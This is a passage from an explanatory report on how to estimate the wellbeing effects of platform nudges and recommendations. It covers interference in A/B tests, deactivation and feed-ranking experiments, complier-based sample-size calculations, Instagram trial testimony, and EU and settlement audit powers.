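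They argue that both routes would push the control group in the same direction as the boosted group and narrow the gap between them, making their estimates "conservative lower bounds". They also expect the spillover to be small because only a tenth of users had the boost, it changed very little of what those users saw, the platform updates its models in batches, and each person's feed depends mostly on her own history.

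*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result on another platform. In a test, a large recommender promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. Engagement with such content also rose in the control countries, and it rose more in those whose users shared tastes with users in the treated countries. The researchers acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous, but the pattern is what one would expect if the recommender learned from treated users and applied the results elsewhere.

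The argument that interference makes an estimate conservative assumes that when control users' feeds shift in the same direction as boosted users' feeds, their use does too. This assumption can fail. Suppose the model learns from boosted users that people like celebrities, then shows more of them to control users who don't, and those users leave earlier. If this lowered the control group's night use by 0.01, the true effect of the boost would be 0.047, and the experiment would overstate it at 0.057.

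Interference can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. For example, a campaign's reminders might bore people and lower boosted users' night use by 0.02, while what the recommender learns from the reminders raises everyone's night use by 0.05. The experiment would show a fall of 0.02, and the platform would report that the campaign had helped people sleep, even though night use had risen by 0.03 among boosted users and by 0.05 among control users.

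Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that when a platform compares two learning algorithms that share data, the worse one can look better. An algorithm that never experiments does badly on its own because it can get stuck on a poor choice. When it shares data with one that does experiment, it benefits from the other's discoveries without the losses from experimenting, so it looks like the better of the two. If the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much, the comparison still ranks the two correctly.

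Competition can also make the argument fail. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, note that creators who pay for promotion have limited budgets, so showing their videos to treated viewers leaves less money to show them to control viewers. If boosted users' extra hours at night used up those budgets, control users would get different videos and might watch less.

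In experiments that randomise creators instead of viewers, treated and control creators compete for the same viewers' time, which can bias the estimated effect. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023), a case study at the video app Douyin, reports that this bias can be as large as the effect itself. On Weixin Channels, another Chinese short-video platform, Zhan and colleagues compared an ordinary experiment with a more resource-intensive one that split viewers and creators into separate groups that did not interact. For one outcome, a new algorithm appeared significantly beneficial in the ordinary experiment but significantly harmful in the separated one. These findings don't show that the sleep-reminder result is wrong, since that experiment randomised viewers, but they are a reason not to assume that interference only shrinks effects.

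There is a further complication if the platform wants to know what would happen if it boosted the reminders for everyone. In the experiment, boosted users' feeds learned mainly from the 90% of people without the boost, and after a full rollout there would be no such people. Adapting the model of Brennan and colleagues to a 10% treatment group gives

bias = 0.9 × (B₀ − B₁) + 0.1 × (C₀ − C₁)

B₁ is the amount of night use that boosted users' data add for a boosted user, and B₀ is the amount that ordinary users' data add. C₁ and C₀ are the same quantities for a control user. The claim that the estimates are conservative depends on C₁ being larger than C₀, which makes the last term negative. But the B term has nine times the weight of the last term. If ordinary users' data improve a boosted user's feed more than boosted users' data do, perhaps because they cover a wider range of videos, the B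 term is positive and the experiment could overstate the effect of a full rollout.

An auditor can look for these problems by changing the share of users who get the boost. Li and colleagues suggest watching the overall average as a platform extends a new algorithm to more people. If the algorithm seems better in each comparison but the average gets worse as more people get it, the comparisons probably show the effect in the wrong direction. For a sleep campaign, the warning sign would be that reminders appear to reduce night use while night use across the whole platform rises.

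Separate worlds would remove the problem, but each would have fewer videos and less data to learn from, so the recommendations would get worse. Brennan and colleagues found in simulations that keeping the two groups' data apart reduced the bias from sharing but could introduce a new bias, because having less data worsens some algorithms more than others.

### Nudging a user's friends

So far, one user's influence on another has been a nuisance. But researchers use the peer encouragement designs mentioned earlier to measure that influence, by randomly nudging a person's friends instead of the person herself.

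Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, ran such an experiment on Facebook for three weeks in 2012. They randomly varied how the posts of 48.9 million users looked to their friends. For instance, some versions showed a comment box already open below the post, while others made friends click to open it. Uptake was the number of likes and comments a user received, and one outcome was how often that user posted.

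The layout changes raised the feedback people received by only 0.2% to 1.3%, but with so many users this was enough to estimate the effects of feedback. Receiving 10% more feedback led people to write 0.7% more posts and give others about 1.1% more likes and comments. An ordinary comparison of users who received more and less feedback, adjusted for past activity and social circle, gave estimates of these effects that were 317% to 498% larger.

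Luo and colleagues compare their results with a 0.7% increase in posting, which they cite as the effect of the encouragement. That figure is actually the effect of 10% more feedback. The encouragement raised feedback by at most 1.3%, which implies an increase in posting of less than 0.1%. The gap between that effect and the 2.18% rise in total app use is therefore even larger than they suggest, which is a reason to want the sleep-reminder result replicated before relying on its size.

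Nudging a user's friends does not eliminate interference. Eckles and colleagues expected some because their users all belonged to one network, and they checked that their finding on posting held when they allowed for a good deal of it. A recommender can also still learn during the experiment. If a platform prompted people to wish their friends goodnight and its feed treated each message as a sign of interest, the estimate would again combine a person's reaction with the recommender's response.

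### The missing outcome

The sleep-reminder experiment measured time on an app, not sleep, mood or wellbeing. Luo and colleagues say it is still an open question what the changes meant for users' welfare.

More use between 1 and 5 a.m. is worrying, because most people awake then ought to be asleep. But the platform's data don't show what users would have done instead. Some would have slept, and others would have lain awake or watched similar videos in a rival app. A shift worker on a break might have lost nothing. In the paper's model, people watch more because the feed suits them better, which seems like a benefit. The campaign assumed that more night viewing was bad for people, but the usage data neither confirm that nor rule it out.

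The platform could have surveyed users to find out how the reminder affected their wellbeing. Suppose a reminder lowered the average complier's wellbeing by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, as the video did in the first section. The boost would then lower the average for everyone assigned to it by 0.1622 × 0.20 = 0.032. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a difference that small would take about 60,000 answers in each group. The researchers' sample had 100,000 people in each group, and the platform had assigned the boost to millions.

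## What experiments that measure wellbeing say about nudges

Researchers who have measured wellbeing have mostly randomised something much bigger than one recommendation, such as access to a whole platform or the ranking of an entire feed.

### Paying people to leave Facebook or Instagram

The largest of these experiments took place before the 2020 US presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports how leaving either platform affected American adults' mood. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the outside academics had final authority over the analysis and Meta could not block any results.

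Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds. People who clicked said what weekly payment they would accept for deactivating their accounts, and only those willing to do it for $25 a week could take part. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for the first week only. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five more weeks away.

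After the election, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks. The researchers combined the answers into an index of emotional state, measured in standard deviations.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Clicked on the invitation | 673,388 | 319,271 |
| Agreed to deactivate and enrolled | 43,249 | 42,658 |
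| In the main analysis | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Difference in uptake between the groups | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| 95% interval (approximate) | 0.030 to 0.090 | 0.008 to 0.074 |

Uptake in this experiment means staying away. Participants could log back in at any time if they gave up the payment, and some did. During the last five weeks, people in the control groups used the platform on about 90% of days, compared with 15–20% in the groups offered $150. Allcott and colleagues measured each person's uptake as

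D = 1 − U / U_C

where U is the share of days on which she saw at least five pieces of content, and U_C is the control group's average. D is 1 for someone who never used the platform and 0 for someone who used it as often as the average control participant.

The effect of staying away is the effect of the $150 offer divided by the difference in uptake, as in the LATE formula. The offer therefore improved the index by about 0.871 × 0.060 = 0.052 on Facebook and 0.893 × 0.041 = 0.037 on Instagram. The calculation assumes that someone who stays away half the time gets half the effect, but this assumption makes little difference with uptake this high.

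The Facebook result is statistically strong. The Instagram result has a p-value of 0.016 before adjustment, but it misses the study's significance threshold after adjusting for the 61 outcomes the researchers tested, most of them political. Both effects are small. The rise in happiness among people who left Facebook is equivalent to about one in twenty of them moving up a step on the scale, for instance from "sometimes" to "often". According to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, about five times the effect of leaving Facebook.

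The researchers also compared subgroups, but had not planned to do so in advance, so the results are exploratory. Leaving Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than younger adults (p = 0.046 for the difference). On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 improved the most, by 0.111 standard deviations (p = 0.002). That fits public concern about Instagram and young women, but the evidence that the four groups of men and women differed at all is weaker (p = 0.062).

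### Who left for the money

The compliers are people who would stay off the platform for six weeks for $150 but would otherwise have kept using it. The estimate excludes people who took the offer and then logged back in, and the many more who never entered the experiment because they ignored the invitation or wanted more than $25 a week. Fewer than one in 500 of the Facebook users whom Meta invited were in the main analysis.

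The researchers weighted their results to match heavier users of each platform on race, education, party and recorded activity. Weighting cannot correct for how attached people are to a platform if nobody recorded it. Someone who would refuse $100 a week to leave Facebook may benefit greatly from it, or may have a habit that makes them miserable. Leaving such people out could therefore bias the estimate in either direction.

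People in the deactivation group stood to get $125 more than people in the control group. The money, or the prospect of it, could also have improved their mood directly, which would violate the exclusion restriction. If the payment improved the index by 0.01, the effect of leaving Facebook would be 0.060 − 0.01 / 0.871 = 0.049.

### From a whole platform to one recommendation

Dividing the effect of leaving Facebook by the minutes people gave up, then multiplying by the minutes a notification adds, may not give a good estimate of the notification's effect. Leaving reduced use of the Facebook phone app by 37 minutes a day among participants whose phones the researchers tracked, whereas a notification might add ten minutes on one evening.

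If a person's mood depends only on that day's use, ten minutes of use should lower it by 10/37 × 0.060 = 0.016 standard deviations for the day. If the harm instead builds up over the five weeks, the total is 35 × 37 = 1,295 minutes, and ten minutes should lower mood by 10/1,295 × 0.060 = 0.0005 standard deviations. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, these effects are 0.03 and 0.001 of a point. The estimates differ by a factor of 35, and nothing in the experiment favours either.

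Both calculations also assume that harm is proportional to use. But ten minutes of use at eleven at night may cut into a user's sleep and so do more harm than ten minutes at lunch. If every minute did equal harm, heavy users should have gained more from leaving, because they gave up more minutes. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between people with above-median and below-median use. This result doesn't support proportional harm, but subgroup estimates are too imprecise to refute it.

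The people have to be similar too. A user who will leave Facebook for $25 a week may also be the sort of person who ignores its notifications. She would then be a complier in the deactivation experiment but a never-taker in the notification experiment.

These estimates are also hard to apply to nudges because they mostly reflect swapping one app for others. People who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the freed time on other apps, so their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes a day. If all apps do equal harm per minute, the whole improvement came from those 9 minutes, and the harm per minute is about four times what the first calculation implied. But people who left Instagram did not measurably reduce their total use, so on the same assumption leaving should not have helped them. A late notification may replace another app, a conversation or sleep, and its estimated harm would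 depend on which it replaced.

The effects of leaving also depend on what other people do, and each participant left while nearly all her friends stayed. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, the companion article on political outcomes, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) warn that removing many users at once could change how people get information and what the media cover. A notification sent to millions could also have group effects, and an experiment in which people leave individually can't measure either kind.

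Removing an influence may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that moving people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one on X (formerly Twitter) made their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, partly because they kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. If wellbeing works similarly, experiments that measure the benefit of leaving a platform could understate the harm of being drawn into it.

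### Changing the feed

The experiment on X also measured life satisfaction. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey, and the researchers found no significant effect on wellbeing.

This is an intention-to-treat result, so it estimates the effect of being assigned a feed. About 85% of participants said they had stuck to theirs always or most of the time. If the other 15% in each group had used the opposite feed throughout, the groups would have differed in actual use by 70 percentage points, and the effect of using a feed would be about 1.4 times the effect of being assigned it. This adjustment leaves an estimate of zero unchanged but widens the range of effects consistent with the data.

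A longer experiment changed feeds without telling people how. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension. For up to six months around the 2024 election, the extension either left a user's feeds alone or applied one of five new rankings. Two moved compassionate or thoughtful posts up, and one of those two also moved insults and outrage down. Another two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

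Participants rated their wellbeing on the WHO-5, a standard set of five questions about the past two weeks, such as how often they had felt calm and relaxed. The average effect of the five rankings was −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.040 to 0.034. Estimates for the individual rankings ranged from −0.016 to 0.013. The rankings did change another outcome, reducing hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations.

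This too is the effect of being assigned a ranking, not adjusted for how much of it participants saw. The extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media, and participants spent an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day using the three sites on their computers. A null result from so little exposure is weak evidence about a feed that someone scrolls through for an hour.

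People did report a difference when the questions were about the platforms. Stray and colleagues also asked whether participants had recently learned something useful, had a meaningful connection with someone, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. An index of these answers got worse by 0.038 standard deviations (p < 0.01), mainly because of the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. An auditor using only a general wellbeing scale would have missed this change. The platform questions alone might have led them to assume that people's lives had got worse.

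### Silencing notifications and blocking the internet

In *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues tested the common advice to turn off push notifications. They logged the phone use of 205 people and asked a random subset to disable notifications for a week. Disabling notifications had no detectable effect on how often people checked their phones, on screen time or on whether they felt in control of their use. Those who disabled notifications felt that their checking was less of a habit, but they became more afraid of missing out.

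These are effects of being asked to turn notifications off. An analyst could not divide them by the change in screen time to estimate the effect of phone use, because the denominator would be close to zero. The results also suggest that the exclusion restriction would fail, because if fear of missing out rises while use stays the same, notifications or their absence affect people in some way other than through phone use.

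However, the trial is small. A simple comparison of two groups of about 100 people has a margin of error of roughly 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the effect that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook. Daily diaries reduce the noise somewhat, but the trial could easily have missed an effect that small.

A trial at the other extreme shut off all mobile internet. Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 participants to install an app that blocked it on their phones. Two weeks of blocking improved mental health, wellbeing and attention, according to Texas McCombs' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Comparing everyone assigned to the block with everyone else gives the effect of the request, which would be smaller than the effect of going without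 mobile internet if some people removed the block. The block also takes away maps, messages and music along with every feed, so its effect is an even poorer guide to the effect of a single recommendation than the effect of leaving Facebook is.

### A chatbot trial in which people chose their own dose

In each of these experiments, the researchers reported the effect of something they had randomly assigned. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial of ChatGPT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. But they let participants choose how long to talk. They asked for at least five minutes a day, and average daily use ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

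People who used the chatbot more finished the trial lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. For each additional standard deviation of daily use, loneliness was 0.03 points higher on a 1-to-4 scale and emotional dependence was 0.10 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale. One heading in the paper uses causal language (daily use "impacts loneliness"), but the abstract more cautiously describes a correlation.

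The caution is right, because how long people spent talking to the chatbot was not randomly assigned. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more because of the breakup.

The comparisons between voice and text are less secure than they look because the main analysis compares people who spent the same amount of time talking, which can undo the random assignment. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average and to the text chatbot for 4.4. Suppose lonely people talk for six minutes by text and eight by voice, while everybody else talks for four minutes by text and six by voice. Among those who talk for six minutes, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are. Voice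 would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect. This may partly explain why Fang and colleagues found voice users less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04 points, after adjusting for time.

An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked. This comparison measures the effect of being assigned a style, but the style can't serve as an instrument for time because voice changes the conversation itself as well as its length. To measure the effect of time, the researchers could have kept the chatbot the same and asked people, at random, to talk for at least five or at least fifteen minutes.

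The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

Allcott and colleagues had both an experiment and ordinary usage data for the same people, so they could check how misleading comparisons of heavy and light users can be. They compared different users after adjusting for recorded traits, and they also followed the same users over time. Both methods gave estimates that differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and sometimes had the wrong sign.

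### Who answers the survey

Platforms can record viewing for every user, but they learn about wellbeing only from people who answer questions. In the deactivation experiment, 10% of Facebook participants and 13% of Instagram participants did not complete the final survey. People in the deactivation groups were about two percentage points more likely to complete it, perhaps because they expected more money.

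A two-point gap in response rates can matter when the effect is this small. If the extra respondents were the happiest 2% of their group, they alone would raise its average by about 0.05 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues calculated bounds by removing the extra respondents in the most and least favourable ways. In the least favourable case, the index still improved for Facebook, but for Instagram it could have worsened by up to 0.025 standard deviations.

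In the experiment on X, about 18% of the people who completed the first survey did not complete the last. Dropout was much higher in the feed-ranking and chatbot trials. In the feed-ranking trial, only 3,739 of the 9,386 people completed the last survey. Stray and colleagues found that people with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than people with ordinary ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an altered feed could drive away its unhappiest users and keep an equal number who would otherwise have got bored and left.

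In the chatbot trial, 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished. The researchers also excluded people for what they did after assignment, such as skipping three days in a row or sending too few messages. If one style of chatbot discouraged lonely people from taking part, the average for the group assigned to that style would leave them out.

### What participants know and remember

People know when they have deactivated Facebook, and many have heard that social media is bad for them. If one in twenty answered "often" instead of "sometimes" because they expected to feel happier, that alone would produce the increase in happiness the experiment found. The control group also deactivated for a week, which reduces this risk because everyone took part in the same kind of study, but people still knew whether they had been away for one week or six.

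Stray and colleagues largely avoided the problem by having control participants install the same extension, with the same page-loading delay, and by not telling anyone which ranking they had. A platform can do the same with notifications, as long as it sends its survey to both groups and doesn't mention the notifications in it.

A long recall period can also make an effect harder to detect if people answer the survey after the intervention ends. In the deactivation study, participants answered questions about the past four weeks. They did so between 4 and 18 November, after their accounts were restored, so someone who answered on the last day was describing two weeks without the platform and two weeks with it. However, adjusting for the response date made little difference to the results.

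The effect of one notification would be much harder to detect if the survey asked about a longer period. Suppose, as in the first section, that 20% of nudged users watch a video that lowers their next-day rating by 0.20. A survey the next day needs about 39,000 answers in each group to detect the change. If users instead rated the past four weeks and the rating were an average over 28 days, the change would be 28 times smaller. With the same spread of answers, the platform would need about 31 million answers in each group.

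### Large harms behind a small average

An average improvement of 0.060 standard deviations could mean that everyone who left Facebook felt very slightly better. It could also mean that 5% of people felt 1.2 standard deviations better, which would change their lives, and the rest felt no different. Or 10% could have felt 1.2 better and another 10% felt 0.6 worse, perhaps because they used Facebook to keep in touch with their families, while the rest felt no different.

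Analyzing subgroups helps identify badly affected people only if they share a trait that somebody recorded. The average effect for young women on Instagram is nearly three times the overall one, but it may still hide a minority with much larger effects. The experiment also excluded anyone under 18, so it cannot settle the argument about teenagers.

An auditor can learn more by looking at the share of people who are doing badly as well as the average. Suppose 4.0% of users rate their day below 3 out of 10 without a notification and 4.2% do so with one. If 20% of notified users watch the video and nobody else does, then under the usual assumptions the increase among compliers is 0.2 / 0.20 = 1 percentage point. So at least one complier in a hundred rated their day below 3 because of the video. The share could be higher, because the video may also have kept other compliers from rating their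 day that low, and the experiment measures only the net change.

This approach can also need far fewer people. If the video lowered the rating of that one complier in a hundred by four points and did not affect the rest, the average over all users would fall by 0.008. Detecting that fall would take about 980,000 answers in each group, whereas detecting the rise from 4.0% to 4.2% would take about 154,000.

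## What platform records and legal powers let an auditor estimate

In August 2026, former Meta data scientist George Volichenko told a jury in Oakland, California, that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up Instagram's features against excessive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). One of these features, Take a Break, prompted a ten-minute pause once a session passed a set length, and users had to switch it on themselves. Volichenko worked on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, and one of his first tasks was to measure how many teenagers used the tool. He also said that Instagram considered turning the reminder on by default but rejected the proposal because it would have hurt the app's core metrics.

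Four states were suing Meta, which owns Instagram, for allegedly designing its platforms to hook children and hiding the dangers. According to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), Meta's lawyers denied this and tried to show that the company was sensitive to the risks of overuse. Mosseri testified that fewer people used the feature than he had hoped, and that he wished the company had fixed it sooner. The states and Meta settled the next day, so the jury never ruled on this evidence.

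Reports of the trial disagree about how many teenagers used the tool. Stanciuc's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* (2026) gives 1.8%, from internal documents that lawyers put to Mosseri. Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026) gives Volichenko's figure of 0.18% for the first half of 2022. The figures may cover different periods or count different things, or one may contain a decimal point error. Uptake was tiny either way, but a tenfold difference matters a great deal to anyone planning an experiment.

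### Opting in and opting out

When Meta publicised the tool, it announced that more than 90% of the users who switched it on had kept it on. As Stanciuc points out, this could be true even if almost no teenagers used it. Mosseri confirmed that Meta never told parents or the public about the low uptake.

The 90% figure describes people who wanted a reminder enough to find the setting and switch it on, so it is weak evidence about everyone else. Suppose 2,000 of a million teenagers opt in, and the reminder raises their wellbeing by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. Suppose also that if the reminder were on by default, those 2,000 and 598,000 others would leave it on. If the others gained only 0.02 each, their total gain would still be about 20 times that of the volunteers. If the reminder irritated the others and each lost 0.01, the default would do harm overall, because the volunteers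 already had the reminder and would gain nothing more from the change. The volunteers' records would look the same in both cases.

An auditor could find out by randomising the default. Z is 1 if the reminder starts switched on and 0 if it starts switched off, and uptake means having it on. The 2,000 volunteers are then always-takers, the 400,000 teenagers who would switch it off are never-takers, and the other 598,000 are compliers. If the platform instead offered the same reminder as an opt-in tool to a random half of teenagers, the compliers would be the volunteers, none of whom are compliers when the default is randomised.

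A default also makes some of the usual assumptions harder to defend. A teenager who would have turned the reminder on herself might turn it off if she felt the app was imposing it, which would make her a defier. A never-taker could be annoyed at having to find the setting and turn it off. The auditor must also decide whether uptake means having the reminder or obeying it. According to Stanciuc, Volichenko's team found that under 0.165% of teenagers on Instagram had enabled the tool and paused when prompted. If uptake means taking the break, the exclusion restriction fails for anyone who ignores the prompt but worries about her screen time because of it.

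Meta made Take a Break the default for teenagers' accounts in late 2024, after the states sued it. If Meta kept the old setting for a random group during the change, its records may already contain a randomized experiment. If it changed everyone at once, the auditor can only compare teenagers before and after, and anything else that happened at the time could explain a difference.

### How low uptake inflates the sample

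Let c be the share of compliers and e the effect on them in standard deviations. The intention-to-treat effect is c × e. To detect it with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly this many survey answers in each group:

n = 16 / (c × e)²

Halving the share of compliers therefore quadruples the sample. The table gives the numbers for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations among compliers.

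| Experiment | Compliers | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in tool, lower reported uptake | 0.2% | 400 million |
| Opt-in tool, higher reported uptake | 1.8% | 4.9 million |
| Uptake similar to the sleep-reminder trial | 16% | 62,500 |
| Default that most teenagers keep | 59.8% | 4,500 |

The first experiment would need more people in each group than live in the United States, so no auditor could run it. Because the estimates of uptake differ ninefold, the required sample sizes differ 81-fold.

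The last row is a little too optimistic, because people who keep a default out of inertia may benefit less than people who went looking for the tool. If the effect on them is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the experiment needs about 112,000 answers in each group. That is still practical for a platform with millions of teenage users.

Volichenko testified that people at Meta feared an opt-out safety feature would cause large declines in core metrics. If they were right, turning the feature on by default would have changed many teenagers' use of the app, and Meta could have measured the effect on wellbeing with a fairly small survey. But their forecast does not show that the feature would have made anyone feel better.

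Platforms can also study the volunteers with a small experiment by randomising after they opt in. The app would give the tool immediately to a random half of those who asked for it and make the others wait a month. Nearly everyone in the experiment would be a complier, so 1,600 people in each group would be enough. At an uptake of 0.2%, the platform would need to offer the tool to 1.6 million teenagers to find those 3,200 volunteers. The waiting group might be disappointed, and a month without a tool they wanted could do them some harm. The result would also apply only to volunteers.

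If people don't use a tool because they haven't heard of it, a message about it might increase its use. The Jerusalem Post's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in landmark trial* reports that Mosseri said few teenagers knew about the feature. If a message to a random half of teenagers raised uptake from 0.2% to 5%, the experiment would need about 690,000 answers in each group. The compliers would be teenagers who wanted the tool once they knew it existed.

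### The records an auditor needs

An auditor can estimate the LATE of a single randomised nudge from the mean rating and the uptake rate in each group. To calculate its standard error, she also needs the number of people in each group, the variances of ratings and uptake, and the covariance between them. A platform can put all of this in a short table that contains no individual's data, so privacy is a weak reason for withholding it.

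The auditor would also want a list of every experiment the platform ran. If a company tested 40 notifications that had no effect on anyone, about one would show a statistically significant benefit by chance, and the company could publish only that one.

An auditor needs individual records to estimate the harm of adaptive sequences of nudges. The table shows which assumption each kind of record helps an auditor check and what an outsider could still estimate if the platform withheld only that kind.

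| Record | What it helps to check | What an outsider can estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of every nudge decision | Random assignment and overlap | Effects that depend on a model of how the platform chose |
| History that the system used for each decision | Sequential ignorability | The effect of a first nudge sent by simple lottery, but not of the adaptive sequence after it |
| Delivery and exposure logs | Relevance, and whether uptake means what the analyst thinks | The effect of assignment, but not of seeing the nudge |
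| Use by every other route | One-sided noncompliance | The effect of assignment, or of a tap if the nudge works only through taps |
| Wellbeing surveys sent whatever the user did | Whether the two groups' respondents are comparable | Effects on app use, but not on wellbeing |
| Follow-up over months | Whether effects last, fade or change sign | Short-term effects |

No record can fully confirm monotonicity or the exclusion restriction, because both concern what the same person would have done or felt in a situation that never happened.

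Delivery logs can mislead if the platform keeps them only for users it nudged. Suppose the app assigns a late notification to half its users, but 30% of phones are off at eleven. The next day's outcome averages 6.80 for users whose phones were on and 7.47 for the others, for an overall mean of 7.00. Even if the notification has no effect, comparing the users who received it with the whole control group gives a loss of 0.20. The platform can avoid this by also recording which control users' phones were on at eleven. An analyst can then compare users whose phones were on in both groups. She also needs fewer users, because she has excluded those the notification could not have reached.

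A survey inside the app causes a similar problem, because the nudge can affect who sees it. Suppose half of the control group opens the app the next day and reports an average wellbeing of 7.00. In the nudged group, the same sort of people open it, along with another 5% of users, whose wellbeing averages 6.00. The nudged group's average is then 6.91, so the nudge appears to lower wellbeing by 0.09 even though it changed nobody's wellbeing. Sending the survey by text message to everyone in both groups would be safer.

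Outsiders can run experiments without a platform's help, such as those that paid people to leave Facebook or used a browser extension to change people's feeds. They can also text a video link to a random half of a panel of volunteers. This would estimate the effect of watching the video on people who follow a researcher's link. Those people may differ from the ones who follow the platform's recommendations, which the platform picks for each user from a long viewing history.

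### What EU law can obtain

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce these risks and lists testing and adapting their algorithms among the possible measures.

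Article 37 makes each of these platforms pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditors access to all relevant data. The auditors judge whether the company met its legal duties. This doesn't require estimating an effect, so a company could pass without anyone having run a randomised experiment on its notifications.

For an outside statistician, Article 40 is more promising. It lets researchers request data that a platform does not publish, if a national regulator has vetted them and they are studying systemic risks in the EU or ways to reduce them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, list individual histories of exposure and engagement and the results of A/B tests (a company's own randomised experiments) as examples of data researchers may request.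 These examples cover several rows of the table above. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

When it investigates a platform, the European Commission can demand information, inspect premises and order the platform to explain how it designs and tests its recommender system. It can also fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, so researchers may not get data promptly even when they have a right to them.

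None of these provisions expressly requires a platform to randomise its nudges or to ask users how they feel. If a company logs no probabilities and runs no surveys, an auditor cannot get that data even when a request succeeds. Regulators could try to obtain such data through the binding commitments that companies can offer to end an investigation. For example, a company might agree to introduce a screen-time break for a random half of users first and survey both groups.

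Besides the TikTok cases described earlier, the Commission is pursuing Meta. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission preliminarily found in April 2026 that Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep out children under 13, and that in July it issued preliminary findings on addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides. To establish a breach, the Commission must show that a company did not properly assess or reduce its risks. It does not have to estimate the average harm to any group of users, so an auditor cannot treat a finding against a feature as an estimate of how much harm the feature does.

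### Experiments hidden in the Meta settlement

The settlement that ended the Oakland trial may produce better evidence than the trial did. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18. By default, they will have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, and will get no notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. An independent auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources" and can report concerns to the states.

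The auditor's main task is to check compliance, but the timetable also leaves room for an experiment. According to PPC Land, the six-month period for the product changes began on 27 August 2026, so it ends in late February 2027. Meta could switch on the night block for a random half of teenagers a month before the others and survey everyone. If the block changed access for 80% of them, about 2,500 answers in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Randomising whole schools or towns would require more people but would be more realistic, because a teenager may react differently to a block if her friends are still chatting in the comments at night.

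The agreement also requires pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and a notice after any 15-minute session. Meta must give the auditor data on how well the pauses work among teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and among those who average at least 90. These groups could be misleading if Meta defines them by current use, which the pauses are meant to change. Suppose half of the teenagers in the 90-minute group spend 95 minutes a day on the apps and the other half spend 150, for an average of 122.5. If the pauses cut the first half's use to 80 minutes and don't affect the second half, the first half leaves the group and the group's average rises to 150. The pauses would seem to have increased heavy use, although nobody used the apps more. Meta should instead group teenagers by how much they used the apps before the pauses began.

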